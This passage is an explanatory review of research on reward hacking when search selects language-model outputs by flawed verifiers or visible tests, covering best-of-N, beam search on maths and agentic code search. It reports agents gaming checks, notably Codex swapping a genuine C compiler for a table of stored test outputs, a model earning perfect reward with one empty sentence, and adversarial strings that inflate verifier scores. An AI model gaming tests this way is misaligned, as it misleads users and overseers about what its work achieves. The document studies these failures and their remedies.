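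They propose hedging, which means relying less on the highest score. Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The scores have no effect when λ is 0, and the method behaves like ordinary best-of-N when λ is very large. They also introduce best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and has only one setting to tune.

The HedgeTune algorithm chooses the setting by finding the point where more optimization stops improving true quality. It requires a sample of answers whose true quality is known, for example from a stronger judge that is too expensive to run on every candidate.

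In one test, the researchers made a reward model misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. With about 50 or more draws, tuned soft best-of-N improved true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on a gold model's preferences, sometimes with a quarter of the labels corrupted. When the resulting scores always conflicted with true quality, ignoring them worked best.

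### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal policy. Part of their answer depends on coverage, a number that is larger when the model is less likely to produce the ideal policy's answers.

On tasks with right and wrong answers, the ideal policy can be taken to be the model itself with its wrong answers removed. If the model's solve rate is p, each correct answer is 1/p times as likely under the ideal policy as under the model, so the coverage number is 1/p. It is 1.25 for a solve rate of 80% and 100 for a solve rate of 1%.

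Once N is at least 1/p, the shortfall on such a task is at most a constant times

e^(−Np) + ε√N

where ε is the reward model's typical error on the model's answers (the square root of the mean squared error). The first term shrinks as N grows, because the search becomes less likely to miss every correct answer. The second term grows because a larger search reaches rarer answers, and a reward model can be badly wrong about these while having a small average error.

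Suppose ε = 0.05. Reducing the first term to 0.05 takes about 4 draws when the solve rate is 80%, and about 300 when it is 1%. The second term is then 0.10 on the easy task and 0.87 on the hard one. These figures aren't predictions, because the constant is unknown, but they show that hard tasks carry more risk because the search must draw more candidates to find a correct one, and each draw is another chance to find an error in the reward model. The formula describes the worst case. Huang and colleagues construct examples in which the loss grows like ε√N, but it may be much smaller for a particular reward model.

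InferenceTimePessimism is a proposed alternative to picking the highest-scoring candidate. It calculates a cutoff from the candidates' scores and rejects every candidate below it. It then goes through the rest in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A very high score makes a candidate more likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it. A setting called β controls how cautious the method is. For a fixed β, the guaranteed level of quality does not fall as the number of candidates grows.

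The benefit of the pessimistic method was clearest with a weak reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Huang and colleagues used the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST reward model to choose among answers from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. Compared with a single draw, best-of-N with 8,192 draws reduced accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%.

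Many of the differences in their other tests were too small to separate from chance. In theory, this is likely because best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal on tasks with right and wrong answers. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, since the researchers used the best value of β but a fixed N.

Both remedies require some knowledge of true quality. HedgeTune needs examples whose true quality is known, and the ideal β depends on the reward model's error and the coverage.

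### A robot with a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, the verifier is a physics simulator, so the researchers could add errors to it and compare the results with those from a perfect version. A simulated robot arm attempted 60 tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate, while avoiding obstacles and human hands. The robot's policy repeatedly proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions. The verifier predicted the outcome of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score.

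The researchers tried three errors: random noise in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands, and one that responded too strongly. They ran each task 10 times per condition. The table pools the results over all 60 tasks, and its last row combines the three errors.

| Verifier | Proposals (N) | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
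| Not needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Faulty | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, even the faulty verifiers helped a little, although they lost most of the safety benefit. The steepest declines come from tasks and groups of tasks that the researchers selected after seeing the results. One was the group of hardest human-safety tasks, tested with the arm that responded too strongly. Its safe completions fell from 82% to 70%, as mentioned earlier, and its rule violations rose from 10% to 18% as N went from 30 to 75.

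Safe completions fell from 41 to 35 out of 50, which could be chance. With 18 runs per task, the fall was similar, from 77% to 64%, while the perfect verifier stayed above 80%. But the predicted reward also fell in this group, so it isn't a clear example of scores rising while quality drops. The easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks, tested with noisy positions, are a better example. Their average predicted reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202 over the same range of N, but the true reward fell slightly and safe completions dropped from 16 to 10 out of 50.

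Individual decisions give better evidence of how selection goes wrong. The researchers took saved decisions from the runs with noisy positions, removed every action the verifier predicted to be unsafe, and chose the remaining action with the best progress score. Of the chosen actions, 95 were unsafe when they considered only the first 5 proposals, and 161 were unsafe when they considered all 75. Some of this increase may come from 268 decisions that the 5-proposal count leaves out because no action looked safe. But the number of unsafe actions the verifier missed also rose with N in the two faulty arms, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42, and those counts have no such exclusions. A stricter safety filter based on the same predictions would not catch these actions, because the verifier already rates them as safe.

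Soft best-of-N with 75 proposals raised safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0% for the arm that responded too weakly and from 47.8% to 52.2% for the one that responded too strongly. With noisy positions, the gain was only about one percentage point, and the best setting was different for each error.

The researchers also used true rewards from saved decisions to choose new relative weights for safety and progress. Combined with soft selection, the new weights raised safe completions to 86% in the human-safety group, where the rate had fallen to 70%. In the arm that responded too weakly, however, the new weights reduced safe completions from 54.2% to 48.8% across the 57 tasks not used to choose them.

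## Searching step by step through maths solutions

Best-of-N selects once from a set of finished solutions, whereas beam search uses a process verifier's scores after every step to select which partial solutions to continue. This saves the compute needed to finish hopeless solutions, but gives the verifier's errors many more chances to affect the result.

### Why pruning adds selection pressure

Snell and colleagues ran beam search against a learned process verifier, which most papers call a process reward model. In each round, they kept the highest-scoring quarter of the pool and drew four next steps from each survivor, as in the first section's example with a budget of 16. After at most 40 rounds, they chose an answer from the final pool.

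With a budget of 256, 64 partial solutions survive each round, so a ten-step solution has to score in the top quarter about ten times. If the scores at different steps were unrelated, a random path would do this about once in a million tries, whereas best-of-256 keeps one solution in 256. In practice, the scores at neighbouring steps are closely related, so selection is much less strict than one in a million, but each round is still another chance for an overrated step to be kept.

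A larger budget also adds pressure, even though the search still keeps a quarter of the pool. With a budget of 4, only one partial solution survives each round, so the verifier always compares continuations of the same beginning. With a budget of 256, it also compares different beginnings. If it overrates one of them, that beginning can grow from a single survivor to 256 candidates in four rounds, and every finished solution will then contain the same mistake.

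Search also can't recover a path once it has been pruned. If there is one correct path and the verifier keeps it 95% of the time at each step, the path has about a 60% chance of surviving ten steps. Best-of-N can still choose a wrong solution at the end, but it doesn't discard a correct one partway through.

### The first result on easy and hard questions

Snell and colleagues tested this on 500 competition questions from MATH, using Google's PaLM 2-S* model. They sorted the questions into five difficulty bins by solve rate and tried budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 in each bin. They measured how often the chosen final answer was correct.

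The baseline was a weighted form of best-of-N. It adds up the verifier's scores for all solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Beam search chose its final answer in the same way.

- On the two easiest bins, beam search got worse as the budget grew, but best-of-N did not.
- On the next two bins, beam search consistently beat best-of-N.
- On the hardest bin, no method made much progress.

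Across all questions, beam search did much better than best-of-N at small budgets but often did worse at large ones. A third method, lookahead search, wrote out up to three further steps before scoring each partial solution. This should make the scores more accurate, but lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same total budget. Snell and colleagues suggest two reasons, that the extra steps used up the budget and that a stronger search exploits the verifier more. The comparison can't distinguish between them.

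Reading the solutions revealed two kinds of exploit: some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. In one example, the model converts between made-up units and reaches the right answer with a score of 0.92. It then adds "And we're done!", a sentence announcing the final answer and an empty step, each scoring about 0.9. The padding does no harm here, but filler that keeps a score of 0.9 can displace from the search unfinished solutions to the same question whose scores are still low.

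To explain the difference between easy and hard questions, Snell and colleagues suggest that the verifier is already mostly right on easy ones, so more search mainly amplifies any irrelevant features the verifier has learned to reward. On hard questions, they suggest, the model rarely writes a correct solution without help, so guidance helps more. They say this matches intuition, but their results don't show which features, if any, the search amplified.

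The final vote could produce the same pattern. On an easy question, most of the 256 independent solutions agree on the right answer, and the weighted vote is very reliable. Beam search produces solutions that share their opening steps, so the vote may count one mistake many times. Beam search could therefore lose accuracy on easy questions even if its verifier were no easier to exploit on those questions.

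### Best-of-N against majority voting

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, found a similar pattern without any pruning. They compared the accuracy of answers chosen by best-of-32 and by majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no verifier. Two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered the same 500 MATH questions, and the researchers used 10 samples per question to set its difficulty level. Best-of-32 was less accurate than voting on the easiest questions and more accurate on the hardest. A tree search that returned its highest-scoring solution was also less accurate than voting on the two easiest levels.

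Using majority voting as the baseline explains part of this. If a model solves a question 80% of the time, a vote among 32 solutions is almost never wrong, so another method can do little better and may do worse. If the model solves a question at most one time in ten, the most common answer is usually wrong, and even a weak verifier can do better. The result therefore doesn't show that verifiers make more mistakes on easy questions, or that extra search lowers accuracy on them.

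For each question, Li and colleagues also took the wrong solution that the verifier scored highest and counted how often its final answer appeared among all the samples. In most cases it appeared fewer than five times, and common wrong answers rarely got the top score. They attribute this to verifiers being trained on a narrow range of solutions and scoring unusual ones inaccurately. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the solutions more varied, lowered the accuracy of best-of-N, while the accuracy of voting held steady except at the highest temperatures. Tree search worked best when it was only 3 to 5 steps deep.

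Their remedy, CRISP, groups the solutions by final answer and adds up the scores in each group:

group score = number of solutions × average score

If scores are summed across candidates that share a final answer, a wrong answer that appears once with a score of 0.95 loses to a correct answer that appears ten times with an average score of 0.6, because the correct answer's total is 6. Snell and colleagues used essentially this weighting in their baseline, which may help explain why their best-of-N did not decline on easy questions.

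CRISP also stops early if all the solutions agree, and returns their answer. Otherwise it takes the opening steps of the best solutions in the leading groups and samples complete continuations from them, so it prunes less often than beam search. The table shows accuracy with a process verifier, except for voting, which doesn't use one. GSM8K is the easiest of the three sets and OlympiadBench is the hardest.

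| Model and questions | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Beam search | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 83% | 87% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, MATH | 64% | 61% | 73% | 76% |
| Qwen, OlympiadBench | 31% | 34% | 34% | 39% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 91% | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Llama, MATH | 57% | 62% | 56% | 67% |
| Llama, OlympiadBench | 16% | 23% | 15% | 26% |

Grouping alone probably didn't produce most of the gain. On MATH, weighted best-of-N with the same verifier scored 60% for Qwen and 62% for Llama, no better than ordinary best-of-N. CRISP's results also depend on the verifier. With an outcome verifier, it scored 49% for Llama on MATH, worse than voting. Adding up scores helps only when the correct answer is fairly common. A correct answer that appears twice and scores 0.9 each time loses to a wrong answer that appears ten times and scores 0.5 each time.

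The beam search column doesn't fit the finding from Snell and colleagues very well. With Llama, beam search trailed best-of-N by 1 point on the easiest question set, 6 on the next and 8 on the hardest. With Qwen, it was well ahead on the two easier sets and level on the hardest. The OlympiadBench sample had only 200 questions, so an 8-point difference is 16 questions.

### Losing every correct path

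In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found that verifier-guided search reduced coverage more on hard problems, compared with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct, even if no method identifies which one.

They tested two kinds of process verifier. One predicts whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and the other predicts whether its steps are correct. The table shows how coverage with beam search differed from that with repeated sampling for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model. The levels are MATH's own difficulty labels. "Unfamiliar" means the researchers left all problems of that level out of the training data.

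| Problems | Outcome predictor, 1 solution | Outcome predictor, 32 solutions | Step checker, 1 solution | Step checker, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6% | −3.1% | +8.5% | −11.6% |
| Level 2 | +23.0% | −6.0% | +18.9% | −24.4% |
| Level 3 | +21.3% | −15.6% | +12.1% | −42.5% |
| Level 4 | +17.7% | −19.3% | +13.5% | −43.8% |
| Level 5 | +7.0% | −23.9% | +2.5% | −37.8% |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1% | −25.8% | +8.1% | −46.1% |
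| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2% | −32.8% | +5.0% | −39.1% |

Beam search helped when each method produced one solution and hurt when each produced 32. The comparison gave beam search an advantage, because it drew eight candidates at every step for each path it kept.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined searches that kept 8 of 64 partial solutions at each step. They counted a partial solution as valid if the model could reach the right answer from it within 4 tries on GSM8K or 16 on MATH. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the outcome predictor at some step discarded every valid partial solution. In the other failures, the model had at some step produced no valid partial solution.

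These selection failures were most common when few candidates were valid, partly because a small number of valid candidates is easier to lose by chance. A verifier that ranked 64 candidates at random and kept 8 would lose every valid one 0.2% of the time if 32 were valid, but 43% of the time if only 6 were. So a single bad ranking can end the search on a hard problem, where few candidates are valid, even though a useless verifier would rarely block the search on an easy one.

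One remedy was to choose survivors partly at random, with better odds for higher scores. At the highest temperature the team tried, the choice was nearly uniform. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best candidate is only about 11% more likely than the worst to fill a given place. This still improved selection accuracy by 6.1% on MATH and 11.2% on both unfamiliar sets. The test measured only whether at least one valid path survived, which favours a varied selection, because a strict ranking may fill all eight places with similar solutions.

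### How coverage and accuracy can disagree

Much of the disagreement between Snell and colleagues and Yu and colleagues could come from what they measure. Suppose a model solves an easy question 80% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. It draws 32 independent solutions to each, and the final choice among them is right 10% of the time on the hard question. Suppose also that beam search loses every correct path in 5% of searches on the easy question and 50% on the hard one, and otherwise finishes with only correct solutions.

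| Method and measure | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Independent solutions: at least one correct | 100% | 81% |
| Independent solutions: chosen answer correct | 100% | 10% |
| Beam search: either measure | 95% | 50% |

Beam search lowers the accuracy of the chosen answer on the easy question and raises it a great deal on the hard one. It lowers coverage on both questions, far more on the hard one. The same mistakes in the same search produce both patterns.

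Coverage is the right measure when something, such as a proof checker, can reliably recognise a correct solution. Accuracy matters to someone who needs one answer and has no such checker. But the choice of measure can't fully explain the results, because Li and colleagues also measured accuracy and their Llama results still got worse on harder sets.

### How wide a beam is useful

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on the size of the pool. In their model, each score is the candidate's true quality plus random noise with spread σ. One candidate is correct, and its quality is higher than that of all the others by Δ. The highest score among the wrong candidates rises with the size of the pool, for the reasons given in the previous section. It catches up with the correct candidate's expected score when the pool reaches about

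n̂ = 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²))

When beam search gives each of k survivors k continuations, the pool has k² candidates, and the largest useful width is √n̂, rounded down. If Δ equals σ, this width is 1 and search is not worthwhile. The width rises to 2 when Δ is twice σ and to 9 when Δ is three times σ, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because several candidates may be correct and the search keeps more than one. They expect search beyond the limit to degrade performance, but this doesn't follow from their model. As with best-of-N, random noise alone cannot make the top scorer worse than a random pick. A decline would require another kind of error, such as a type of wrong step that the verifier consistently scores too highly.

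Their experiment compared beam search with drawing a single next step each time, and measured accuracy on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One scorer was perplexity, which reflects how predictable the model finds its own text. With it, a width of 4 made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.9 for Mistral 7B. The Llama result had a standard error of 3.4 points, so the decline could be chance. With a process verifier, accuracy rose for all three:

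| Model | Single draws | Beam width 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 75.1% |

The weakest model gained the most. This fits the idea that guidance helps more when the solve rate is low, but that model also had the most room to improve. The results don't show where the process verifier's limit is, because the team stopped at a width of 4, where one run on one subject already took about a week on a single GPU.

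### Whether early scores are reliable

The benefit of step-by-step search can disappear when the baseline is best-of-N. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several tree searches with best-of-8 on 23 maths benchmarks, using a Qwen maths model and its matching process verifier. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy and the best beam search 71.9%, which is not a significant difference. The tree searches also generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct in 79.8% of cases, so a better verifier could have raised best-of-8 accuracy by up to 7 points without tree search.

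Cinquin and colleagues also built a search that keeps drawing next steps until the possible gain in score no longer seems to justify drawing more. This should have helped if the process verifier were reliable at every step, but the search reached at most 71.4%, significantly below best-of-8.

The verifier's scores correlated at about 0.5 with final correctness near the end of a solution, but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Correlations were also lower on problem sets outside the verifier's training data. The team attributes the weaker early correlation to poor scoring of early steps, but some of the drop is unavoidable because the outcome is still open at that point. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of success would predict the outcome less well early in a solution than near the end. The cause makes little difference to beam search, which has to prune on those early scores either way.

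Accuracy also depends on how the step scores are combined. For best-of-8, using the last, lowest or average step score gave about 72% accuracy, while adding the scores up gave 67.6%. A sum favours solutions padded with filler steps, because each one adds to the total. *Stop Summation* reports that summed rewards also lead models to exploit high-scoring steps during training, and that taking the minimum greatly reduces this.

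### What process verifiers reward

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested the verifiers directly, first by editing solutions and measuring how the scores changed. Rewording a solution barely affected its score, as it should. But inserting a false assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 with a Qwen verifier and only 0.15 with one from Skywork. Deleting the question lowered Qwen's average by just 0.07, so this verifier often gave a high score even with no question to check the solution against.

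They then searched for strings of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that raise the scores of flawed solutions. Strings found on one set of problems raised the smaller Skywork verifier's average score on another set from 0.31 to 0.92. The strings were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The larger Skywork verifier's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell slightly. Each set contained only eight solutions.

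The Qwen verifier resisted those strings, but a model trained to maximise its scores still exploited it. Within 100 training steps, the model earned a perfect reward with zero accuracy by writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so the verifier had nothing to penalise. With the smaller Skywork verifier, rewards rose above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. Rewording the trained model's solutions removed 43% of the gain in reward, so style accounted for much of the gain.

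The numbers don't carry over to beam search, because this experiment trained the model, while beam search can only choose among steps that the unchanged model already writes. But the one-sentence answer resembles the one- and two-step solutions that Snell and colleagues saw, which a search can find without changing the model. The training problems came from AIME and were so hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that there were few correct solutions to reward, so the experiment can't show whether easy problems would have been safer.

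Other evidence suggests that some verifiers do judge easy problems better. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that one verifier wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter. This supports the assumption that Snell and colleagues made about easy questions. It is also consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that correct paths were discarded on hard questions, although this verifier judged whole answers, not steps. The same verifier correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that existing process verifiers give unreliable scores to the output of reasoning models, a newer kind of model that writes a long chain of thought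 before answering.

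## Tree search over whole software systems

Step-by-step search on maths problems has to score unfinished work. A coding agent that builds a large program can instead run, test and score each version as a whole, then build the next version from one it already has. Zhao and colleagues studied this kind of search in *SpecBench* and measured the hacking gap, which is the visible pass rate minus the final pass rate.

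SpecBench has 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which covers one feature on its own, such as pointers in a C compiler. The final tests combine the same features, for example by reading the fields of a data structure inside a loop that also does pointer arithmetic. An agent that builds what the specification describes should pass both sets.

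The researchers ran about 2,000 searches with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that works with many models. Strong and weak models reached similar scores on the visible tests, and the strongest passed nearly all of them.

### What each search strategy keeps

The coding agent writes code in sessions of up to 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers. An outer program decides which version the agent works on next and which version to hand over at the end. Zhao and colleagues compared three of these outer programs:

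- AIDE keeps every version in a tree, along with its visible score. It usually builds on the highest-scoring version, and it returns the highest scorer at the end.
- Linear keeps only the latest version. Each session starts from wherever the previous one stopped, even if the score has dropped.
- Autoresearch also works on one version at a time, but it holds on to the best version so far.

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe the rules behind the tree search. AIDE starts by drafting a set number of separate programs. If a program crashes, AIDE tries to repair it, up to a limit. Otherwise it asks the model for a single change, typically to the best working version. After N steps, it returns

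s* = argmax h(s)

where h(s) is the visible score of version s, and the maximum is over every version in the tree. Jiang and colleagues built AIDE for machine learning, where h might be accuracy on validation data. Across 16 Kaggle competitions it beat 51% of human entrants on average, and the researchers kept a separate test set out of the search to check its programs.

The other two strategies come from individual programmers. Linear follows the "Ralph loop" of Geoffrey Huntley, who describes it on his website (Huntley) as a brute-force technique that feeds errors back into simple prompts. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, wrote Autoresearch to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Fortune (2026), Autoresearch ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

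Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of strategy affected the hacking gap less than the choice of model. This finding is convenient for three of the four people who wrote SpecBench (Jiang, Srikanth and Wu), because they also wrote AIDE. However, the most embarrassing case reported in SpecBench involved AIDE.

### The compiler that stored its answers

The task was to write a C compiler. The 46 visible tests were small C programs, each using one language feature. Codex wrote the code and AIDE ran the search.

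At one point the search had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which was far from finished but could parse C code and translate it. Later in the same search, Codex instead compiled the visible test programs with GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and stored what each one printed in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" computes a short fingerprint of the program it receives, looks up that fingerprint in the table, and writes code that prints the stored output.

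| Version | Length | Visible tests | Final tests | Hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

AIDE returned the lookup table, as its formula requires. The agent took the shortcut, but the selection rule also contributed to the damage, because the search had already produced a better version. Between these two versions, Autoresearch would also have chosen the lookup table, while Linear would have returned whichever came last.

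The genuine compiler was also unlikely to regain the top score. AIDE usually improves the highest-scoring version, so once the table scored highest, most further work would have gone into the table. But AIDE keeps every version, so the genuine compiler was still in the tree, and a final test of several versions could have identified it.

The gaps from AIDE's searches on this task ranged from 0 to 99 points, with a median of 55. The largest came from lookup tables. The gaps of 0 came from compilers that failed every test, so a small gap doesn't mean that a program is good.

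In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), another benchmark of very long software tasks, agents attempted exploits on 15 of 20 tasks, but none of the exploits earned a reward.

### Features that only work separately

Lookup tables were rare. A much more common failure was the kind seen in the SQL database, a program that stores tables of data and answers queries about them. SQL queries are built from parts such as JOIN, which combines two tables; GROUP BY, which collects rows that share a value; and HAVING, which filters the resulting groups. Agents often wrote separate code for each part, and each piece passed its own visible test.

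A final test might require joining all employees with their departments, grouping the result by a column from the department table, and then filtering it. Zhao and colleagues describe a program whose grouping code couldn't find that column, because the joining code had no way to pass it the new list of columns. The program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the final ones.

This program resembles the rounding program from the bill-splitting example, but its mistake is in the design of the whole program instead of a single line. No part of it was written to fool the tests.

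The search also doesn't reward correcting the mistake, because no change can raise the score of a version that already passes every visible test. Fixing the design would mean rewriting several working parts around a shared record of the columns. A half-finished rewrite would probably break some visible tests, so AIDE and Autoresearch would both rank it below the version they already had.

### Longer programs and weaker models

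The gap grew with code size. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the gap's 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of results exceed, and found that it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. The paper's abstract gives 28 points and doesn't mention that the figure describes the worst results rather than typical ones. The line rises by about 50 points from the JSON parser to the kernel.

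Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R-squared = 0.21). If each of the 30 tasks supplies one data point, the 95% confidence interval for the slope is roughly 7 to 47 points. This suggests a real trend, but the fit is too loose to predict the gap on a new task.

Longer tasks also have fewer visible tests per line, so length itself may not be the cause. The SQL database has only 15 visible tests for 30,000 lines, so an agent could leave much of it unfinished without failing any.

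Weaker models had larger gaps. They scored about as well as stronger models on the visible tests but much worse on the final ones, and their programs more often had features that only worked separately. When every model passes nearly all the visible tests, the gap is roughly

Δ ≈ 100% − s_test

so comparing gaps is almost the same as comparing final scores. A smaller gap then mostly means that the model is better at building large programs. It doesn't mean that the model is less willing to take shortcuts. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, examined 731 benchmark runs by a much stronger model, Opus 4.8 Max, and found that in 57% of them the model had found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word.

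### What longer searches do

With more steps, an agent has more time to improve a genuine program and more chances to find one that merely scores well. Zhao and colleagues found that keeping the best version so far sometimes prevented the gap from growing by a large amount, but it stayed above zero. They conclude that the effect of a longer search depends on how well the visible tests match real use.

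An earlier version of their work, reprinted in the appendix, gives clearer numbers on a different kind of task, in which agents had to speed up 43 GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips). The visible score was the speed of the kernel on its own, and the final score was the speed of training a full model that used it. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel got faster but training didn't, or if training failed.

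By this definition, 73.8% of the results were reward hacking. The gap between success rates on the visible and final measures grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 points after 100. Jiang and colleagues had earlier named GPU kernels as an example of tasks with "a robust evaluation signal", although they were discussing a different set of kernels.

However, the definition is very broad. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of training time and an agent makes it twice as fast. Training then takes 1% less time, which normal variation between runs could easily hide. The result would count as reward hacking even though the agent did exactly what it was asked. The growth with more steps is harder to explain this way, unless later steps mostly worked on kernels that matter little to training.

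The researchers also tried having the model review its own search history for signs of reward hacking and adding any warnings to later prompts. They tested this on the kernels and on 10 algorithm design problems from the ALE-Bench benchmark, where the visible score used only some of the test cases.

| When the model reviewed its search | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, algorithms |
|---|---|---|
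| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each large improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviews after 15% of steps helped with kernels, but reviews after 10% or 20% didn't, and the reason is unclear. Reviewing each large improvement gave the best result on kernels and the worst on algorithms. Reviews don't change the score, so a version that exploits the visible tests still wins if the model fails to recognise the exploit.

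### Adding harder visible tests

If agents fail to combine features because no visible test requires it, adding tests that do should help. To test this, Zhao and colleagues first added visible tests that combine features, then added more that were about as difficult as the final tests. They kept the final tests the same throughout.

With the combined tests added, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks.

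The SQL result is encouraging, but the task has only 11 final tests. Each is worth about 9 points, so a drop of 26 points is about three tests. Part of such a drop could also come from a lower visible score rather than a better program. For example, if a program passes all of 15 simple tests and 40% of 15 combined ones, counting the combined tests lowers its visible score from 100% to 70% and shrinks the gap by 30 points. Zhao and colleagues, however, attribute the drop to agents fixing how the features interact, which the specification had always required.

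For the compiler, they suggest that the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands from a larger set of tests on tightly connected code. Another possible reason is that harder visible tests make the search more likely to select shortcuts. A genuine compiler that passes 53% of the simple tests would probably pass fewer of the combined ones. A lookup table would only need more entries to keep scoring near 100%, so its lead over genuine attempts would grow.

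### Is it hacking or inability?

A program can fail the final tests because the agent couldn't write a better one. Calling this reward hacking seems unfair, and it makes the gap hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues partly accept this objection, saying that on some tasks the combinations are hard to build.

The experiment with added tests offers a rough way to tell whether the agent couldn't do the work or just wasn't required to. If the gap closes when the visible tests cover combinations, the agent could do the work, but the original tests didn't require it. This seems to be the case for the SQL database. If the gap stays the same, the agent probably couldn't do the work, as appears to be true for several of the tasks.

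Some gaps come from neither. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a separate project. The people running that project had checked it against a well-known suite of over 900 C programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the final ones, a gap of 14.5 points. In nearly all of its roughly 50 failures, it accepted a program with an error that a C compiler should reject, such as a function call with too many arguments.

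No one had tested the compiler on faulty programs, and the SpecBench visible tests focus on features of valid ones. Of the 299 final tests, 61 use programs with errors. A compiler that handled every valid program perfectly but never rejected anything would have a gap of about 20 points, twice that of the unfinished 7,900-line compiler, which was far worse. The result also slightly favors the supervised compiler, because 150 of the final tests come from the same suite its developers used.

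Final tests can also be at fault. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken, in some cases because the hidden tests enforce requirements that the task never states. Zhao and colleagues say that their final tests add nothing to the specification, and compilers are normally expected to reject faulty programs. But an agent that relies on the visible tests to learn what matters would have little reason to work on rejecting them.

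Reading what an agent did is a better way to find out whether it cheated. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model judge was very good at recognising clear cases of reward hacking, and that adding held-back tests improved detection only slightly.

Whether the search did harm depends on how the version it returned compares with the best version it had. For the C compiler, the final score fell from 43% to 0%, so selection lost at least 43 points. For the SQL database, the gap was 65 points, but the search may never have had a better version, in which case selection did no harm and the whole gap reflects what the model could write. Most gaps in SpecBench look more like the database's than the compiler's, so they are better evidence that visible tests overstate quality than that search makes programs worse.

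The objection matters less to someone who has to use the program, because a database that passes every visible test but fails two thirds of realistic queries is a problem whether or not the agent could have done better.

### Searches that exploit a mathematical scorer

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches in a similar way. It keeps a population of programs, has a language model rewrite some of the better ones, scores the results and repeats. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used it on 67 mathematical problems, where it matched the best known results on most and improved on several. They also found that the search exploited loopholes in the scorer, which they call a "cheating phenomenon".

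One problem, from Paul Erdős, is whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. To disprove this, the search had to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it. A scorer that allows for small rounding errors could accept a polygon whose corners sit in two tight bunches, because each corner would be almost equally far from all the corners in the other bunch. Georgiev and colleagues therefore divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so that bunching the corners made the score worse. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve found no counterexample.

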